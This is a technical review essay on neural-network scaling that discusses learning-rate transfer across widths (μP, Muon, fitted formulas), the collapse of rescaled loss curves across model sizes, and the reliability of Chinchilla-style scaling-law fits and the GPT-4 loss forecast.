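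In the transformers trained on Wikipedia with Adam, the top 60 directions accounted for most of the reduction in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width throughout training. The residual improved with width, especially late in training. When Ghosh and colleagues varied the learning rate, the top-k curves of narrow and wide networks nearly overlapped, and their minima were close to those of the total loss. The residual was comparatively flat near those minima.

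This fits the hypothesis well, but the evidence is qualitative and uses width 2,048 to approximate infinite width. For the comparison across learning rates, an algorithm also chose k to make the top part as stable and the residual as flat as possible. Some of the agreement therefore comes from how k was chosen, though a suitable k was not guaranteed to exist.

By contrast, Muon's best learning rate shifted more with width in the same setting. Only about the first ten directions behaved alike at all widths. Beyond those, wider networks gained less from a given number of directions but more in total, because Muon spreads each update over many directions. Ghosh and colleagues then tried Dion, a related optimizer that limits how many directions it spreads each update over. Capping the number at 128 greatly improved transfer, as the hypothesis predicts. But the decomposition still looked much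 like Muon's, so top-k directions may be the wrong way to describe what these optimizers keep constant.

The hypothesis also predicts where transfer should fail. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on small photographs and found that the networks learned some images, typically simple pictures of aeroplanes, almost entirely through the top directions. The best learning rate barely changed with width on the easiest quarter of the test images, but on the hardest 5% it fell as networks widened, and the narrow network's best rate performed noticeably worse in wide ones. A proxy tuned on average loss could therefore mislead an engineer who cares mainly about hard cases.

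The shared quantity may also be the curvature of the loss. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Noci and colleagues (2024) found that under μP the largest curvatures converge quickly as width grows. Equal curvature would give narrow and wide networks the same stability limit on the learning rate, but the link to the best learning rate is unclear. Curvature also tends to adjust to the learning rate during training, so two networks trained at the same rate might end up with the same curvature for that reason alone.

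### A fitted formula against μTransfer

An engineer who doubts the theory can fit the best learning rate directly. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Yunhua Zhou and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory compared this approach with μTransfer on mixture-of-experts models. For the fit, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, trying six or seven learning rates per model. They drew a parabola through the losses to locate each minimum, and used a power law to extend the losses to longer runs. The result was

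η = 38.4588 · N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With N and D as plain counts, the formula gives rates about 15 times lower than the best rates listed in the paper, so the constant must assume other units. The exponents match the listed rates. They imply that tripling the parameters lowers the best learning rate by 22%, and that going from 120 to 500 billion tokens lowers it by 39%.

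The formula beat μTransfer at both target sizes. The smaller model had 4 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on another 100 billion as the rate fell. It scored 43.51% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with the fitted rate and 42.23% with μTransfer. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.81% and 40.58%. The larger model had 12 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active for each token, and was four times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. It also did consistently better with the fitted rate over 500 billion tokens.

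Zhou and colleagues conclude that μTransfer scales poorly, but their comparison is a weak test of its width rule. The proxy for the 4-billion-parameter model had a width of 512 and the target 768. Even if the hidden layers' learning rate should not have changed with width, μP would have set it too low by a factor of only 1.5. For the larger target, the width doubled and the number of layers rose from 18 to 30. The shortfall probably comes more from other transferred settings, such as the size of the initial weights, or from the adjustment for longer training.

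That adjustment came from *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025), which divides the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which training is lengthened. The paper tested the rule only with a cosine-decay schedule and warned that it might not hold for others. Zhou and colleagues applied it to μTransfer with a constant learning rate. They also left Adam's averaging settings unchanged, although the full rule adjusts them too. For a run 2.5 times as long, the rule divides the learning rate by 1.58, whereas the exponent that Zhou and colleagues fitted on their own schedule, for the fitted method, divides it by 1.38.

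The models also normalized queries and keys before comparing them, which prevents attention scores from growing out of control and reduces the need for μP. Under the standard parametrization, internal quantities did not blow up as the models widened. When Zhou and colleagues left this normalization out of the calculation, the growth that Yang and colleagues had described in 2022 reappeared.

So the result gives an engineer with a similar model, schedule and budget a good reason to prefer the fitted formula, but it is weak evidence that μP's exponents are wrong. Neither comparison included repeated runs or a search for the best learning rate over the full 500 billion tokens, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one setting.

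### Do separate learning rates help?

Zhou and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate for each part of the network, at 120 billion tokens. Their figures support μP more than their conclusion does.

| Width | Layers | Best shared rate (×10⁻⁴) | Attention and normalization (×10⁻⁴) | Attention rate × width | Experts and router (×10⁻⁴) | Embedding (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 8.75 | 10.5 | 0.27 | 7.62 | 19.5 |
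| 384 | 9 | 7.24 | 6.99 | 0.27 | 6.55 | 8.38 |
| 512 | 12 | 6.36 | 5.80 | 0.30 | 5.93 | 20.0 |
| 640 | 15 | 5.90 | 4.79 | 0.31 | 5.23 | 11.5 |
| 768 | 18 | 5.55 | 3.78 | 0.29 | 4.89 | 10.5 |

As the width tripled, the best learning rate for the attention group fell by a factor of 2.8, so its product with width stayed nearly constant. The best embedding rate was higher and showed no steady trend. μP predicts both patterns, but the models also grew deeper, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of width. The best rate for the experts fell by a factor of only 1.6, which fits the prediction less well.

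These separate rates nevertheless brought almost no benefit. From the middle of training onwards, the 4-billion-parameter model's losses with separate and shared rates differed by at most 0.01. Each part's best rate was within about a factor of two of the shared one, and an error of that size raises the loss only slightly near a flat minimum.

This seems to contradict both Kalra and Barkeshli, who found one module decisive, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who gained considerably from separate settings. The latter tuned 79 settings together, with a budget of 5,000 trials, on a model with 50 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens. The settings included learning rates, weight decay, initial weight sizes and Adam's internal settings for each type of module. They then transferred the best combination, without further tuning, to a model with 7.2 billion parameters trained on 143 billion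 tokens.

| | Kalra and Barkeshli | Zhou and colleagues | Mlodozeniec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Ordinary transformers | Mixture of experts, normalized queries and keys | Ordinary transformers, normalized queries and keys |
| Baseline | One learning rate for all layers, scaled as 1/n | One fitted learning rate for all layers | Best of 2,048 random combinations of shared settings |
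| What they varied | Four scaling rules | Learning rates of four groups, one group at a time | 79 settings together |
| Metric | Predictability, robustness and loss at infinite width | Loss | Training time needed to reach the same loss |
| Result | Embedding rate decisive for stability | Difference of at most 0.01 | 2.3 times faster at 50 million parameters, 1.32 times at 7.2 billion |

Part of the conflict comes from the use of different metrics. In Kalra and Barkeshli's runs, an embedding table that learned slowly mainly hurt predictability, and with 20 tokens per parameter most parametrizations had nearly the same fitted loss at infinite width. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the loss. Small differences in loss look larger when expressed as speed-ups, because loss falls slowly late in training. In the CompleteP experiments of Dey and colleagues, a loss improvement of 0.016 corresponded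 to 11.8% less compute. A difference of 0.01 could therefore correspond to several per cent of the training compute, though the ratio varies between models.

The size of the initial embeddings probably also matters. Zhou and colleagues started them at a typical size of 0.02, whereas the rules in Kalra and Barkeshli's comparison start them at about 1. The same Adam step is therefore about 50 times larger relative to Zhou and colleagues' embeddings. In Kosson and colleagues' terms, a shared learning rate would make the relative updates too small for the embeddings that start at about 1, but not for those that start at 0.02. A direct experiment would be needed to confirm this.

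Search method and scale account for some of the rest. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the learning rate at which one module becomes unstable depends on the rates of the others, so tuning one module at a time can miss good combinations. The gain from tuning modules separately also shrank with scale. They don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or whether separate tuning matters less in large models. The proxy may have been too small, since a shared learning rate tuned at 58 million parameters was slightly off for a model with 483 million, while one tuned at 136 million was practically optimal.

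Their experiments also weaken the case for a single depth exponent. With corrected rules for the small constant in Adam's denominator, learning rates transferred across depth for both α = 1/2 and α = 1, and α = 1/2 gave a slightly lower loss in the largest model tested. Removing the normalization of queries and keys did not bring back the failure that Dey and colleagues reported.

### Whether a rule with the wrong derivation is a similarity law

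A similarity law can hold even if its discoverer believed it for the wrong reasons, but it must account for every relevant quantity. The derivation of μP left out weight decay and assumed that the batch was small relative to the width, but weight decay and the ratio of batch size to width both turned out to affect transfer. An engineer who followed the theory exactly, with standard weight decay, would hold the wrong ratio fixed for most of the run.

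If Kosson and colleagues are right, the quantity to match is the relative change in each layer's output. They found that it stayed close between narrow and wide networks trained with the same base learning rate and independent weight decay. This is a stronger similarity than having the same best learning rate because it concerns how the networks change during training, but it is still partial, since the wider network reaches a lower loss. Zhou and colleagues' formula, which outperformed μTransfer, extends a trend to new values of N and D without matching such a quantity.

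The revised account makes two new predictions, so it does more than fit the law to the data by replacing the ratio after each failure. First, when the batch is small relative to the width, alignment should stay independent of width for longer, and standard weight decay should transfer better than it does in large language models. An experiment that varied batch size and width separately, under both kinds of weight decay, would test this directly. Second, Muon should need less warmup because it can keep alignment low and constant throughout training.

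## Matching dimensionless ratios so that loss curves coincide

A wide network reaches a lower loss than a narrow one even when their relative updates match, but the two can still be closely similar. A ship likewise meets far more wave resistance than its model, and the two forces match only after rescaling. In 2025 two groups showed that the loss curves of small and large networks can also coincide after rescaling, from near the start of training to the end. Researchers call this collapse. It is the closest counterpart so far to two pipes with the same Reynolds number, because it concerns the whole training run and not only the best settings for it.

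### Rescaling a loss curve

The first of these studies was by Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They plot the fraction x of the run completed on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis they plot how far the loss L is above an estimate L₀ of the irreducible loss, divided by the same difference at the end of the run:

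ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀).

If L₀ is 2.0 and a run ends at a loss of 2.5, an earlier loss of 3.0 becomes ℓ = 2 and the final loss becomes ℓ = 1, as it does for every rescaled curve.

Qiu and colleagues trained each network for its compute-optimal length, at which no other split of the same compute between parameters and tokens would give a lower loss. They estimated this length from runs with a constant learning rate. It grew as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 1.02 in one task.

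Qiu and colleagues used μP and Adam to train three-block transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, varying only the width. Some transformers predicted the next pixel of small greyscale images, and others predicted the next character in records of chess games. Simpler networks without attention were trained to fit an artificial mathematical function. For each task and learning-rate schedule, the curves from all sizes nearly coincided. A different task or schedule gave a different common curve, much as each hull shape has its own resistance curve. When the chess transformers were scaled in depth instead, the curves still collapsed fairly well, but with a small shift that Qiu and colleagues could not explain.

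### Closer than the noise between seeds

Two runs of the same network differ slightly if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and often the order of the data. Qiu and colleagues compared the relative spread of the rescaled curves across sizes and seeds, Δ, with the relative spread of a single network's reducible loss across seeds, σ. With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of the run. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end, Δ dropped below σ for as much as the last half of training, an effect they named supercollapse.

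Networks of different sizes agree better than copies of one network because each run's loss is divided by its own final value. A run that is 1% above average after 80% of training will probably also end above average, so the division cancels much of the excess. Only the noise from the last fifth of the run remains, and a falling learning rate keeps it small. Qiu and colleagues derived how Δ should shrink as the learning rate and the remaining training time decrease, and their measurements followed the prediction under many schedules. If they had divided by the average final loss over several seeds, Δ would have returned to about σ. Supercollapse is therefore partly a product of the rescaling, and it does not let anyone predict a run's final loss more precisely than the seed noise allows.

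Even after rescaling, the loss curves may not coincide. In the networks without attention, Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with one learning rate for all widths, and the curves separated, even among the smaller networks, whose final losses were virtually the same as under μP. In the chess task, they raised the exponent for training length from 1.02 to 1.2, so a model eight times as large trained on about 12 times as many tokens instead of 8.3 times. Final losses became only slightly worse, but the curves no longer coincided. A review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), accordingly lists similar loss curves as a way to test whether engineers have implemented μP correctly.

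### Why the size cancels

Collapse follows from a simple formula for the loss. Suppose that, at a constant learning rate,

L = L₀ + t^(−β) + p^(−α),

where t is the number of tokens processed, p is the number of parameters, and the units of t and p absorb any constant factors. Compute is proportional to tp, so with fixed compute, 1% more tokens means about 1% fewer parameters. This lowers the time term t^(−β) by β% of its value and raises the size term p^(−α) by α% of its value. At the best division the two changes cancel, so

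βt^(−β) = αp^(−α).

At the end of a compute-optimal run, the time term is therefore r = α/β times the size term, whatever the size of the network. At an earlier fraction x of the run, the time term is larger by a factor of x^(−β). Substituting both facts into the definition of ℓ gives

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1).

The number of parameters no longer appears. The table illustrates this with α = β = 1/2, so r = 1 and, a quarter of the way through training, the time term is twice its final value.

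| | Small network | Large network, optimal length | Large network, trained only as long as the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Time term at the end | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Loss above L₀ at the end | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss above L₀ after a quarter of the run | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Rescaled loss after a quarter of the run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The last column shows why the curves don't collapse when training length grows with network size at the wrong rate. If every network trains for three times its optimal length, the ratio of the two terms changes by the same factor for all of them, so the size still cancels. Collapse is therefore evidence that training length grows at the right rate, but it does not show that any one run has the optimal length.

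The formula is a fitted law. It matched the image task well and the chess task less well, and real losses may contain more than two terms. Qiu and colleagues proved that with more terms the curves generally coincide only in the limit of large networks. They also proved that exact collapse requires the best loss at each level of compute, minus the offset, to follow a power law. That proof does not cover schedules that bring the learning rate to zero, which are common and gave the closest collapse.

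Under such schedules, the curves still coincide even though they no longer follow the formula. The proposed explanation uses a simplified model in which gradient noise raises the loss by an amount proportional to the current learning rate and to the size of the noise. At any given fraction of a run, the noise was nearly the same multiple of the reducible loss for networks of all sizes. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies every network's curve by about the same factor. With one fitted constant, this model predicted the image transformers' losses for several schedules, sizes and training lengths. It is not clear why the model works so well, since in the comparable textbook case the noise would scale with the total loss, including the irreducible part.

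### Tokens per parameter, the AdamW timescale and the schedule

Engineers who build language models usually change width, depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay together. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether loss curves still coincide when all of these change. It found that, under μP, the curves of models of different sizes coincide if the models have the same number of tokens per parameter (TPP), the same AdamW timescale τ and the same learning-rate schedule.

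TPP is the number of training tokens D divided by the number of parameters N. With more tokens per parameter, a larger share of the improvement comes early and the curve then flattens. If the exponents α and β both equal a, and v is the TPP divided by its compute-optimal value, the formula from the previous section becomes

ℓ(x) = (1 + (vx)^(−a)) / (1 + v^(−a)).

With a = 0.35, the reducible loss a tenth of the way through a compute-optimal run is 1.62 times its final value. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, the ratio is 1.38.

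TPP is the right ratio to hold fixed only if the exponents α and β are equal. Otherwise the right ratio is D^β/N^α. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) multiplies the test losses of networks with many combinations of N and D by N^α and plots them against this ratio. The losses fall on one curve, much as friction factors do when plotted against the Reynolds number. But α and β come from measurements, whereas the exponents in the Reynolds number come from the flow equations. The exponent of 1.02 for chess was close enough to 1 that holding TPP fixed would have been almost the same rule.

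The timescale τ comes from AdamW's weight decay. Because each step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight and adds a new update, the weights are a running average of past updates that reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing this by the total number of steps, D/B for a batch of B tokens, gives

τ = B/(ηλD).

τ is a ratio of two lengths of time, so it is dimensionless, like a Reynolds number. When τ is small, the initial weights soon lose their influence, but the network averages over fewer noisy updates. With a constant learning rate, the loss then falls quickly at first and levels off at a higher value. If the learning rate falls to zero, the averaging period lengthens towards the end of training, and a small τ produces a pronounced late drop in the loss.

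Suppose an engineer has trained a 1-billion-parameter model at τ = 0.2 and wants the loss curve of a model ten times as large to have the same shape.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens, D | 20 billion | 200 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 20 |
| Steps | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Tokens per batch, B | 1 million | 4 million |
| Averaging period at τ = 0.2 | 4,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
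| Required ηλ | 0.00025 | 0.0001 |

If μP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.00125, their weight decay must fall from 0.1 to 0.08. Independent weight decay, which helped learning rates transfer in the previous section, would instead keep ηλ at 0.00025. That works when the runs have the same number of steps, but here it would reduce τ to 0.08.

The best evidence for τ comes from models with 610 million parameters trained at 80 tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate in one set of runs, the weight decay in another and the batch size in a third. Runs with the same τ had loss curves of very similar shape, regardless of which setting was varied. This is the same kind of evidence as Stanton and Pannell's friction data for air and water.

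Loss curves roughly coincided for models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters at 20 TPP and a τ of about 0.3. Training the largest took about 1,000 times as much compute as training the smallest. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also plots how well a finished model predicts each training batch, in the order it saw them. The shape of this curve depends mainly on τ, and is similar across model sizes when τ and TPP match. Matching these ratios therefore makes more than the loss curves similar, much as matching the Reynolds number makes the whole flow similar and not just the drag.

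The rescaled loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not coincide. Meta trained all of the models on 2 trillion tokens, so TPP ranged from about 286 for the model with 7 billion parameters to 29 for the one with 70 billion. Their τ also varied. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the mismatch to badly scaled τ, but the differences in TPP alone would have prevented the curves from coinciding. The mismatch does not show that any of these models was badly trained, since a company may have good reasons to give a small model more data per parameter.

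The converse inference, from collapse to compute-efficient training, is also weak. Bergsma and colleagues call collapse a signature of such training because earlier work found that the best τ depends only on TPP. But in their own experiments, curves coincide when τ is the same, whether or not it is the best value, so the curves of a family of models with the same poor τ would collapse too.

### Celerity and the fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter run

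Bergsma and colleagues then trained Celerity, a family of language models, to make use of collapse. They trained five sizes, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, each at 20, 80 and 234 TPP. The longest run used 909 billion tokens. They used CompleteP to scale width and depth, tuned τ on a small model, and adjusted weight decay to give each larger model the required τ. They chose 234 TPP as a compromise between training compute and model size. By their estimate, training at 234 TPP takes 67% more compute than compute-optimal training to the same loss, but gives a model with 62% fewer parameters, which takes less compute to run.

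The curves coincided closely at 80 TPP, on both training data and held-out text. At 20 TPP they differed slightly early in training. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to warmup, which lasted a tenth of the run or 375 million tokens, whichever was shorter. Warmup therefore took about 7% of the smallest run at 20 TPP but 0.5% of the largest, so the schedules did not quite match.

The most practical use of the rescaled loss curves was to help find a bug. In the first run of the 1.8-billion-parameter model at 234 tokens per parameter, the smoothed training loss began to rise only after 90% of training. But the run had started to diverge from the rescaled curve of the 500-million-parameter model at about 60%, roughly 130 billion tokens earlier, when the job restarted on a different allocation of processors. Further tests traced the problem to a numerical error in the loss code that occurred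 only with certain batch sizes per processor. After the code was repaired and the run restarted from before the divergence, it followed the smaller model's curve closely.

In this case, collapse helped show when a fault began, but only after the loss had visibly risen. To catch a fault during training, engineers need to rescale the run's loss curve before they know its final loss. Bergsma and colleagues choose the divisor that best aligns the curve between 25% and 50% of the run with the smallest model's curve. A fault already present in that interval could distort the divisor and so go undetected.

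The same alignment gives an estimate of the final loss, which can shorten the search for good hyperparameters. Bergsma and colleagues tried several weight-decay values on models with 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters and predicted each run's final loss from its first part. When they made the predictions after 30% of training for the smaller model and 10% for the larger, the value with the lowest predicted loss was almost as good as the true best. Picking the run with the lowest loss at that point failed for the smaller model. Loss curves from very large batches were too noisy to align.

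They also fitted a formula for the curve's shape as a function of τ and TPP, using only 111-million-parameter models. Its average error on 3.3-billion-parameter models was 0.54%, which is about 0.012 at a loss of 2.3 and not negligible.

### Tests from 2026

Tests published in 2026 have extended collapse more to new kinds of network than to larger ones. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters at Luma AI. These models generate an image from random noise step by step. The compute-optimal training length was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. When they trained each model for this length at a constant learning rate and subtracted the irreducible loss, the rescaled curves coincided. After the first 15% of training, the curves differed no more between model sizes than between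 random seeds.

This comparison with seed noise covers only the models with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters, because Chickering and colleagues did not repeat the larger runs. The test is also lenient, because the training loss varied between batches by four to seven times as much as it improved over 10,000 steps, and such noise can hide real differences. The smallest model passed the collapse test even though it was a clear outlier in their fits of final loss and they excluded it from those fits. They also conclude from the collapse that their models must be close to compute-optimal. The derivation does not support this, since the curves would also collapse if every model were trained for twice or half the optimal length.

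A more precise test compared runs of the same size. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divided the learning rate by the overall size of a layer's weights. With Adam, this ratio is roughly proportional to the relative size of each update. They gave several runs very different learning rates but adjusted the size of the weights at every step to keep the ratio the same across runs. The loss curves then almost coincided without any rescaling. Across 26 comparisons on models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the median difference in loss was 0.0025 and none exceeded 0.005. Changing only the seed of a model with 124 million parameters shifted the loss more, by 0.011 to 0.016, but the matched runs shared a seed and data order, so this noise did not affect them.

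The result suggests why matching τ works. Once weight decay and new updates balance, ηλ determines the relative size of each update, so matching τ also matches how much the weights change over a given fraction of the run. Before they balance, the relative size also depends on the initial size of the weights, which τ leaves out. The ratio that Liu and colleagues used may therefore be more fundamental than τ. They did not test whether using it makes the loss curves of different-sized models coincide, and it is still unknown how the ratio should change with model size, batch size and data.

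### What the three controls leave out

For simple flows, the full list of relevant ratios follows from the equations of motion, but no theorem gives such a list for loss curves. The derivation of collapse assumes a formula for the loss, and the argument for τ uses a simplified quadratic loss with one weight. Even this simplified case has another ratio, the initial size of the weights relative to the noise in the updates. If that ratio differs between models, their curves differ early in training, but the gap fades if the run is long enough for the initial weights to lose their influence.

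The experiments also suggest that matching TPP, τ and schedule is not always enough to make loss curves coincide. At 234 TPP, the larger Celerity models matched on all three but departed from the common curve late in training. Their loss on training data fell more than expected, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. Larger models may have memorized repeated passages more easily, and none of the three controls accounts for repetition in the data. The architecture can matter too. When Liu and colleagues removed the normalization of queries and keys in the same-size comparisons, the average difference in loss rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052. It rose to 0.018 when they also fixed the adjustable scale factors in the remaining normalization layers. They had no explanation for this second increase. Fixing the scale factors should have made the size of the weights matter less.

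Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity with their earlier models, which had a different architecture, vocabulary and data mixture and a quarter of the context length. At 20 TPP and similar τ, the loss curves still loosely coincided. However, both families trained mostly on English text and code, and Qiu and colleagues got different curves with chess and images. Bergsma and colleagues also trained only with AdamW and passed through the data only once. They warn that the pattern may change with other optimizers, repeated data or a change of data mixture late in training, all of which are common in practice.

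Qiu and colleagues found the best match when they subtracted the irreducible loss, as their derivation requires, but Bergsma and colleagues found it when they subtracted nothing and divided by the final loss. Under the formula, curves divided this way should not coincide. In the earlier example, with L₀ = 2, the small network's total loss falls from 3.2 after a quarter of the run to 2.8 at the end, and the large network's falls from 2.3 to 2.2, so the ratios differ, at 1.14 and 1.05. Bergsma and colleagues use the reducible loss in their derivation of the effect of TPP, and they leave the discrepancy to future work. Dividing by the total loss also makes differences between the curves look smaller, because a large constant dominates every curve.

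The main difference from fluid mechanics is the divisor. Froude divided resistance by the cube of the hull's length, which he could read off the ship's plans, so a test on the model gave him the force on an unbuilt ship. A loss curve is divided by the run's own final loss, or by the difference between that loss and the irreducible loss, and neither is known beforehand. An engineer can learn from a small run that the loss 30% of the way through will be, say, 1.2 times its final value. Once the large run reaches that point, the engineer can estimate its final loss. Before it starts, predicting its final loss still requires fitting a curve to smaller runs and extrapolating.

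## Loss-scaling fits as predictions of large runs

To predict a large run's final loss before it starts, engineers train a series of smaller networks, fit a curve to their final losses and read off its value at the larger size. The usual curve is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss due to limited data. The explanation of collapse in the previous section used the same formula without its constants. It became standard after Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained.

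### Two sets of constants from the same runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula with an algorithm that adjusts the five constants until the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses agree as closely as possible. The penalty for a mismatch grows as the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. The algorithm can get stuck at a poor fit, so they started it from many initial guesses. To predict the loss of a larger run, one keeps the constants and inserts the larger N and D.

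Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from a published scatter plot. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The team left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the remaining 240.

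| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423, or about 1.921. The refit gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. The same calculation for other sizes, all at 20 tokens per parameter, gives the following losses.

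| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.795 | 1.878 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.693 | 1.817 |

At 1 billion parameters the two fits predict almost the same loss, although their floors differ by 0.124. The original constants have a lower floor but a larger data term (0.477 against 0.356), and these differences nearly cancel. But the cancellation fails as the data term shrinks. At a trillion parameters, the original constants predict a loss below the refit's floor. Small runs therefore constrain the sum of the three terms much better than they constrain the floor.

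Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons for the discrepancy. The Chinchilla paper rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. The unrounded constants, which survived as comments in the paper's source files, fit much better but still not as well as the refit. The rest of the discrepancy arose because Hoffmann's team mistakenly averaged the runs' errors in their code instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the algorithm stopped before reaching the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

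The error also made the fit look far too certain. The paper gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The faulty constants also affected practical advice, since they imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, based on two other methods of analysis, and the refit agrees with those methods.

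### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the embedding table

Before Chinchilla, engineers divided compute between parameters and data differently. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.5 for both. With 1,000 times more compute, parameters grow 155 times and tokens 6.5 times under Kaplan's rule, while both grow 32 times under Hoffmann's.

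Models from the years after Kaplan's paper were accordingly huge and were trained on little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and about the same training compute, did better. The refit predicts only a small difference in loss, with Gopher at 2.000 and Chinchilla at 1.974, but Gopher also took about four times as much compute to run.

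Both groups had fitted real trends in their data. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), attribute most of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embedding table out of N and training many very small models. The table holds a much larger share of the parameters in small models. In a transformer with 4 layers, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it holds about 80% of them, compared with about 3% in one with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same vocabulary.

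A limiting case shows how this distorts the exponent. Suppose that total parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. If a network is so small that nearly all its parameters are embeddings, doubling its width and depth roughly doubles the total, because the embedding table doubles. The number of tokens should then double too, but the hidden layers become eight times as large. Counting only those layers gives 8 times the parameters and 16 times the compute, so the best size appears to grow as C^0.75, since 16^0.75 = 8. Kaplan's exponent was 0.73. In a very large network, the embedding table is a small share of the parameters and the exponent returns to 0.5. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with Kaplan's model sizes and way of counting, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

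Tomer Porian and colleagues instead trained new models for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and identified three causes of its disagreement with Hoffmann's. Kaplan's compute count omitted the output layer, the warmup was too long for the smallest runs, and the optimizer settings did not suit every model size. After they corrected all three, their exponents agreed closely with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected another cause, that Kaplan had not matched the learning-rate decay to each run's length, but Porian and colleagues found that careful decay was not essential.

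A naval architect would call this a scale effect. The embedding table's share of the parameters and warmup's share of the run both differed between small and large networks, and these differences distorted the exponent in Kaplan's fit. If warmup lasts a fixed number of steps, it takes up most of a short run. At low compute, small models trained for many steps then look better than they should, and the best model size appears to grow too quickly with compute.

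The corrected rule has held up well since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed Hoffmann's methods and results in various ways and found that the advice on dividing compute was robust. This does not establish that the predicted loss is accurate. The two sets of constants above show how much the floor can change while the predictions for small models barely change.

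### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known forecast of a large run's loss appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve

L = aC^b + c

to smaller models that it had trained by the same methods, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The test data was code from the company's own codebase, which was not in the training set. The team made the prediction shortly after the run began and used no partial results from it. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

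This one-variable curve follows from the usual formula if every run splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens. The loss above the floor then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the refit's constants the exponent is −0.178, so ten times more compute removes about a third of that excess loss. The refit gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.63 for a model with a hundredth of its parameters and a hundredth of its tokens, and so 1/10,000 of its compute. The forecast was demanding because it had to predict the whole drop over such a range. OpenAI's success is good evidence that a fit can predict the loss of much larger runs when the training methods stay the same.

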